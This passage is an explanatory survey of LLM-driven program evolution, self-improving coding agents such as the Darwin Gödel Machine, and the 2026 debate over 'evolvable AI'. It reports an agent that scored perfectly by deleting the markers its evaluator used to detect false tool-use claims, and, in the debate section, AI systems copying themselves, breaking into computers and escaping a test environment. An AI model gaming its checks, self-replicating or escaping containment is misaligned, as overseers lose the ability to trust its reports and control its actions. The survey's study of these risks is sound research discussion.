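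*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, separated the effect of the search procedure from chance. It tested 30 versions of the procedure with four language models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million samples. The baseline asked the model to change the best program so far. No version was reliably the best across models and problems, and elaborate versions modelled on OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler ones. It worked better to start several versions and drop the weak ones early. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so stronger models might make better use of the elaborate procedures.

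The budget can also change which evolutionary strategy performs best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the length of each run. On one task, the strategy that looked worst after a single run was the best after forty. A paper that reports results at only one budget can therefore favor a strategy that would rank lower at another.

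Some experiments favour evolution more clearly. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write programs that share out a mobile network's capacity. Each method was allowed 64 proposals per run. Plain prompting gained little after the first few, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) compared ways of writing programs that compress the data a language model stores while reading. OpenEvolve scored 79.7 points and two other search methods scored 78.5 and 79.3, which again suggests that the choice of search rule matters little. A strong model writing programs from scratch scored only 71.4, but the search methods started with a good human-designed program, so search does not account for the whole gap.

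Plain sampling is probably enough when a strong model can reach a good solution in one attempt, and building on earlier programs probably helps when it can't. The evidence for any particular system of islands and archives is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues' baseline, which was hard to beat, always built on its own progress, so it was in effect an evolutionary algorithm with a single parent. AlphaEvolve's baseline without evolution never built on its own progress.

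### What changes during a run

Pelleriti and colleagues examined the programs themselves. They collected 121 runs of 100 steps each from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical problems and programming contests. Another language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types, and its labels matched human labels well for most types.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but the edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. Changing the program's basic structure or making it more efficient increased the odds of an improvement by about 55–60%. Adding an outside software library increased them 3.6-fold, but there were only 104 such edits, and this was the only type the language model could not label reliably.

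The runs also restored deleted code. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, often only five steps before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the searches increasingly repeated themselves, although restoring a line isn't always wasteful, since a program may need it again after other changes.

Much of the late progress on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard statistical method, using 24 evaluations for each program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the best result of the whole run, 13 matched or beat it. In one case, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Evolution still produced the structure of these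 programs, but the experiment suggests stopping it earlier and leaving the numbers to a conventional optimiser.

High scores did not always carry over to new tests. In the programming contests, two of the four systems improved on the public tests but got worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost about as many.

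### Agents that direct their own search

In AlphaEvolve and similar early systems, a fixed algorithm chooses what goes into the language model's prompt, and the model only writes the next program. By late 2026 several groups had let coding agents make that choice instead. Coding agents are language models that can read files, run code and plan over many steps.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no outer evolutionary algorithm. A single agent decides what to test, when to go back to an earlier version and when to start again, and it keeps notes on what has worked. The researchers compared it with AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system that adjusts its own search during a run, and allowed both the same number of evaluations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent matched or beat AdaEvolve on all ten sizes of a circle-packing problem. However, ShinkaEvolve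 did better on a task that involves ordering database transactions, scoring 4,329 against the agent's best of 4,237.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) gives an agent a database of every idea and program it has tried. The agent can select programs using the MAP-Elites rule, use a different rule or invent its own. It periodically hands over to a fresh agent, which keeps the database but not the previous agent's train of thought, so it is less likely to stay stuck on one idea. The researchers report better results than earlier systems at lower cost, on problems from biology to chip-level code. The programs would have come first in seven past AtCoder contests, in which people compete to write the best approximate solutions to hard problems. The researchers also found and fixed loopholes in several evaluators from earlier research.

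Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, argue instead that a fixed procedure should direct the search. In their system, an agent writes each program freely, but the procedure chooses the starting point and decides which lessons to keep. Otherwise, they say, one agent's hasty conclusion from a single attempt can mislead all the others. In their tests, letting the agent direct the search lowered the score and raised the cost. Their system spent about 64% less on language-model input and output than CORAL, in which four agents ran their own searches. It also sped up or improved part of OR-Tools, a 680,000-line optimisation library, by up to 16.9%.

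These findings don't necessarily conflict, because agents may direct a search badly in one system and well in another. AgentDiscover restarts its agents and organises their memory differently from CORAL, and Ai and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. In each case, the winning system's developers ran the tests.

There is better evidence that agents benefit from running their own experiments. Peng and colleagues put an agent in charge of each island and let it write small tests before submitting a program. They compared these agents with otherwise identical ones that lacked this ability. On two scheduling and packing tasks, the agents that could experiment produced better programs with all three language models tried. They also beat OpenEvolve, although they submitted only 90 programs per run and OpenEvolve evaluated up to 180.

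General-purpose agents can therefore improve programs without a fixed evolutionary algorithm, often at least as well as systems that use one. They still produce variants, score them and build on the successful ones, but they can also work out why a program failed before changing it, as Turing's experimenter would.

### What the language model brings to the search

A run of AlphaEvolve uses very little computation compared with natural evolution. Suppose it makes 10,000 proposals, and the language model reads and writes 10,000 tokens for each. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the proposals take 2 × 10^19 FLOP in total. That is nearly 22 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Testing the programs takes additional computation, which can range from a negligible amount to far more than writing them.

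That comparison leaves out the computation used to train the language model. Google has not published the figure for Gemini 2.0, but training GPT-4 took about a million times as much computation as generating the proposals in this example. The same training serves all the model's other uses, but the search could not have started without it.

The results reflect knowledge the model learned from human writing. To search for faster matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve successfully combined a standard optimiser with added noise and gradually changing settings. Researchers already used all of these to train neural networks, but the combination was new. Gideoni and colleagues' sampling experiments also suggest that many good solutions are close to what a model can write without evolution. The models had probably not just memorised these solutions, because their training data ended before AlphaEvolve's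 results appeared.

People chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and usually supplied a working program. AutoML-Zero had neither a language model nor a working program to start from, and it made much less progress.

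## Evolving new AI systems out of existing models

Some researchers have tried to evolve AI systems, hoping that each improved system will help produce a better one. Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal was to start almost from nothing. More recent projects start with trained models and either combine them or rewrite the software around them.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls the usual route to general AI the manual approach. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody eventually has to fit them together. His partial list of candidates has more than fifty entries, including memory, planning and rules for setting the size of training steps. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn as many of these as possible by searching for three things together:

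- the architecture of the learner
- the algorithm it learns with
- the environments or data it learns from, and the order in which it meets them

An outer search would produce learners, which would then learn in their environments. The search can be slow and wasteful as long as the learners are quick. Evolution similarly took billions of years to produce people, who can learn a new game in minutes.

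Clune objects to calling this an evolutionary approach, because the outer search could also use gradient descent. In one experiment, his group had a network generate training images for a second network. They improved the first network by gradient descent, calculating how its images affected the second network throughout its training. The images were unrecognisable, but the second network learned to read handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real examples.

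Clune expects the environments to be the hardest part. Selecting bacteria by IQ tests would achieve nothing, in an example he takes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, because they would all fail equally. Later in the search, such a test might reward abilities that lead to a dead end. He therefore prefers an open-ended process like POET, which evolves the environments along with the agents. POET requires that an environment be neither too easy nor too hard, and Clune would also require that agents learn it faster after practising in others.

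Clune expected this approach to overtake hand design mainly because of the history of machine learning. Programmers first tried to write computer vision systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, networks that learned everything from the images did better. Clune also argued that simple methods benefit most as computing gets cheaper, that combining dozens of hand-made parts might take an effort like the Apollo programme, and that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence once. He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but was highly uncertain.

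One of Clune's examples was AmoebaNet's record on ImageNet, which the human-designed vision transformer has since beaten. Language models fit his prediction better, since they learn from data many skills that researchers once tried to program separately. But people still chose their architecture and learning algorithm. Clune allowed for something like this, saying that if a few simple building blocks turned out to be enough, the manual approach would start to resemble his own.

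One objection is that the outer search needs too much computation, because it has to train a learner to evaluate each candidate. Clune accepts that the manual approach uses computation more efficiently, and that it may therefore succeed before enough computation is available for his. He predicts that copying only the essential features of evolution will save "orders of magnitude" of computation, but doesn't say how many. Even for current models, the shortfall in computation is large. At peak speed, all the AI chips of late 2026 could repeat Grok 4's training about 6,000 times in a year, while a single AmoebaNet run trained 20,000 networks. Starting with trained models avoids most of this training.

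### Merging models

In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used evolution to combine language models without further training. They started with three models with seven billion parameters each, one specialised in Japanese and two in mathematics. All three were versions of the same Mistral model, so parameters in the same position had similar functions and the researchers could mix them.

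The search varied how much each model contributed to each layer when their parameters were mixed. It also varied the route that text takes through the layers, which could pass from one model to another. An evolution strategy adjusted both, using accuracy on about a thousand mathematics problems in Japanese as the fitness function. The table shows the results on 250 other problems.

| Model | Problems solved |
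|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| First mathematics model | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics model | 30.0% |
| Evolved route through the layers | 36.4% |
| Evolved mixture of parameters | 52.0% |
| Both | 55.2% |

The gain is large because the parent models had complementary weaknesses. The Japanese model was poor at mathematics, and the mathematics models were poor at Japanese. Recombination is useful in nature for the same reason. But gradient descent had already produced both abilities, and the experiment doesn't show that repeated merging could produce abilities that none of the original models had.

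### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In a coding agent, a program around the language model gives it instructions and tools and determines how it works through a task. Since this program is code, the agent can try to improve it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any interesting change, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

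Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It suggests one general improvement and describes it as a programming task.
3. The parent carries out this task on its own code, which produces a child.
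4. The system tests the child on ten programming problems, and on more if it does well. On SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, the best agents attempt 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

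where a is the share of problems the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Good agents therefore have more children, but the search keeps returning to neglected ones.

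Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in the table are for 50 exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
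| No archive; the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change could hold back everything that followed. Self-modification mattered less, since about three-fifths of the improvement remained when the initial agent made all the changes. Still, 51% of the full DGM's children could edit code, compared with 33% when only the initial agent made changes. This suggests the later agents were better at modifying themselves.

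The comparison is not quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-modification and the one without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% on the 50 exercises. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A lower final score there would be expected if the search had partly selected agents that happened to suit the 50 exercises.

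The best agents could view selected lines of a file, replace short passages, and make several attempts at a problem, using a model to pick the best. Programmers had already built agents with similar features. OpenHands, a hand-designed agent that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench problems. In 2024, Anthropic reported that this model scored 49% on the full benchmark with just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing passages of a file. The DGM had therefore caught up with good human designs after starting from a deliberately poor agent.

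Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the initial agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. It had evolved using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises, and when Zhang and colleagues switched to either of two Claude models, it beat the initial agent by little more than one percentage point. Most of its improvements seem to have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

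In a separate experiment, the researchers used the DGM to try to evolve agents that would not falsely claim to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. The researchers checked the agents from the main experiments by hand and found no similar cheating.

### The successors of 2026

An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, therefore chooses parents by the success of their whole line of descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. The DGM solved 53.3%, only two problems fewer, but used more than twice as much processor time.

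Group-Evolving Agents, another 2026 system, treats a group of agents as the parent and lets its members learn from one another's attempts. It reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, about the same as leading hand-designed agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites higher scores from another team, which used an open-weight Qwen model to reach 78.3% on the set of 60 problems and 93.3% on Polyglot.

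These systems used different models, so the scores don't show how much better the evolutionary methods have become. Better models alone can explain much of the rise. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 74% on SWE-bench with mini-SWE-agent, a hand-written agent of about a hundred lines.

Another line of work lets agents change more of the system. People wrote the DGM's procedure for deciding what to improve, and its agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this procedure was designed for coding and is less useful elsewhere, so it lets the agents rewrite the procedure too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this led to gains in several fields. Letting a system improve how it improves itself is closer to Clune's proposal, though people still choose the tasks and the scores.

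Yu and Yang (2026), in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, evolved the agents' written guidance and skills instead of their code. Agents competed to improve the same research program, and the winners gained rating points, as in chess. The program trained a network that learns from examples, and the agents tried to make the network work with up to ten examples after training with five. In two runs, evolving the guidance throughout gave the best and most consistent results. The top-rated agent from a finished run did worse when used from the start of a new one, in one case worse than the initial agent. Yu and Yang suggest that it had adapted to late refinements and lost the habits useful for early exploration. Two runs of each version are too few to be confident of this.

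Noisy tests are a problem for all these searches. Gideoni and colleagues, whose experiments with simple sampling cast doubt on elaborate program evolution, also compared ways of designing agents for competition mathematics. The automated searches scored each design only three times, so they tended to pick designs that had scored well by luck. On new problems, all the chosen designs did worse than asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

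### Better software or a better model

Apart from model merging, these projects mostly improved the software around a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training programs to produce new models, but they left this for future work because of the computation required. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost them about $350, whereas training a leading language model costs many millions of dollars, so a search that needs 80 children is hardly affordable if each child is a newly trained model.

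Software can help a model use its abilities more reliably, for example by letting it check its work or try again. It can also give the model access to information it never learned. But the gains from each new feature will tend to shrink as the model makes better use of what it has, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the DGM is limited by the capabilities of its model. They have shown that an agent can improve its own software over many rounds, but not that it can train a better model, use that model to build a better agent, and repeat the process.

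Some systems have started to combine the two kinds of improvement. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, an agent that revises its instructions, skills and memory as it works and can also update its underlying model. This goes further than the DGM, but Continual Harness is a single agent adapting during one continuous run, not a population under selection.

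### The debate over "evolvable AI"

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems may soon be capable of Darwinian evolution. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios by who controls reproduction and selection. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy and what to select for. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody controls either, and the systems best at surviving and spreading become common, as in Tierra.

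The paper argues that breeding would be risky too. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Imperfect controls would make this worse by favouring the variants that evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A system wouldn't have to be as intelligent as a person to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the behaviour of mammals.

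The paper describes the DGM as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding, but breeders don't always get the trait they meant to select, as the agent that removed the markers from its own test shows.

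Boudry and Simon Friederich argued earlier, in *The Selfish Machine*, that AI would be gravely dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision, but that companies currently breed it to be obedient. Boudry adds that chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming any harder to control. That example is not very reassuring about coding agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can change software, sometimes including the software people use to test it.

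Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do it. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

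Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. The comparison doesn't address the point about rare failures, because one dangerous dog can do only limited harm. His stronger argument is that an AI system that deceives people in a test doesn't leave more descendants by doing so, and the deception is therefore not evidence of the selfish drives that natural selection produces. One of his readers replied that OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape can do harm without any evolution, but for the models to evolve in the wild, their copies would also have to persist, vary and compete over many generations.

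Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how close the danger is. The two categories alone aren't enough to resolve this, because a system can have some features of each. Rana and Singh propose that regulators check for five properties: whether a system can create new copies, pass on changes, generate variation, undergo selection and act on the outside world. The DGM has the first four within its experiment, although a fixed program handles the copying and selection. It largely lacks the fifth, because its agents ran in isolated environments with limited network access.
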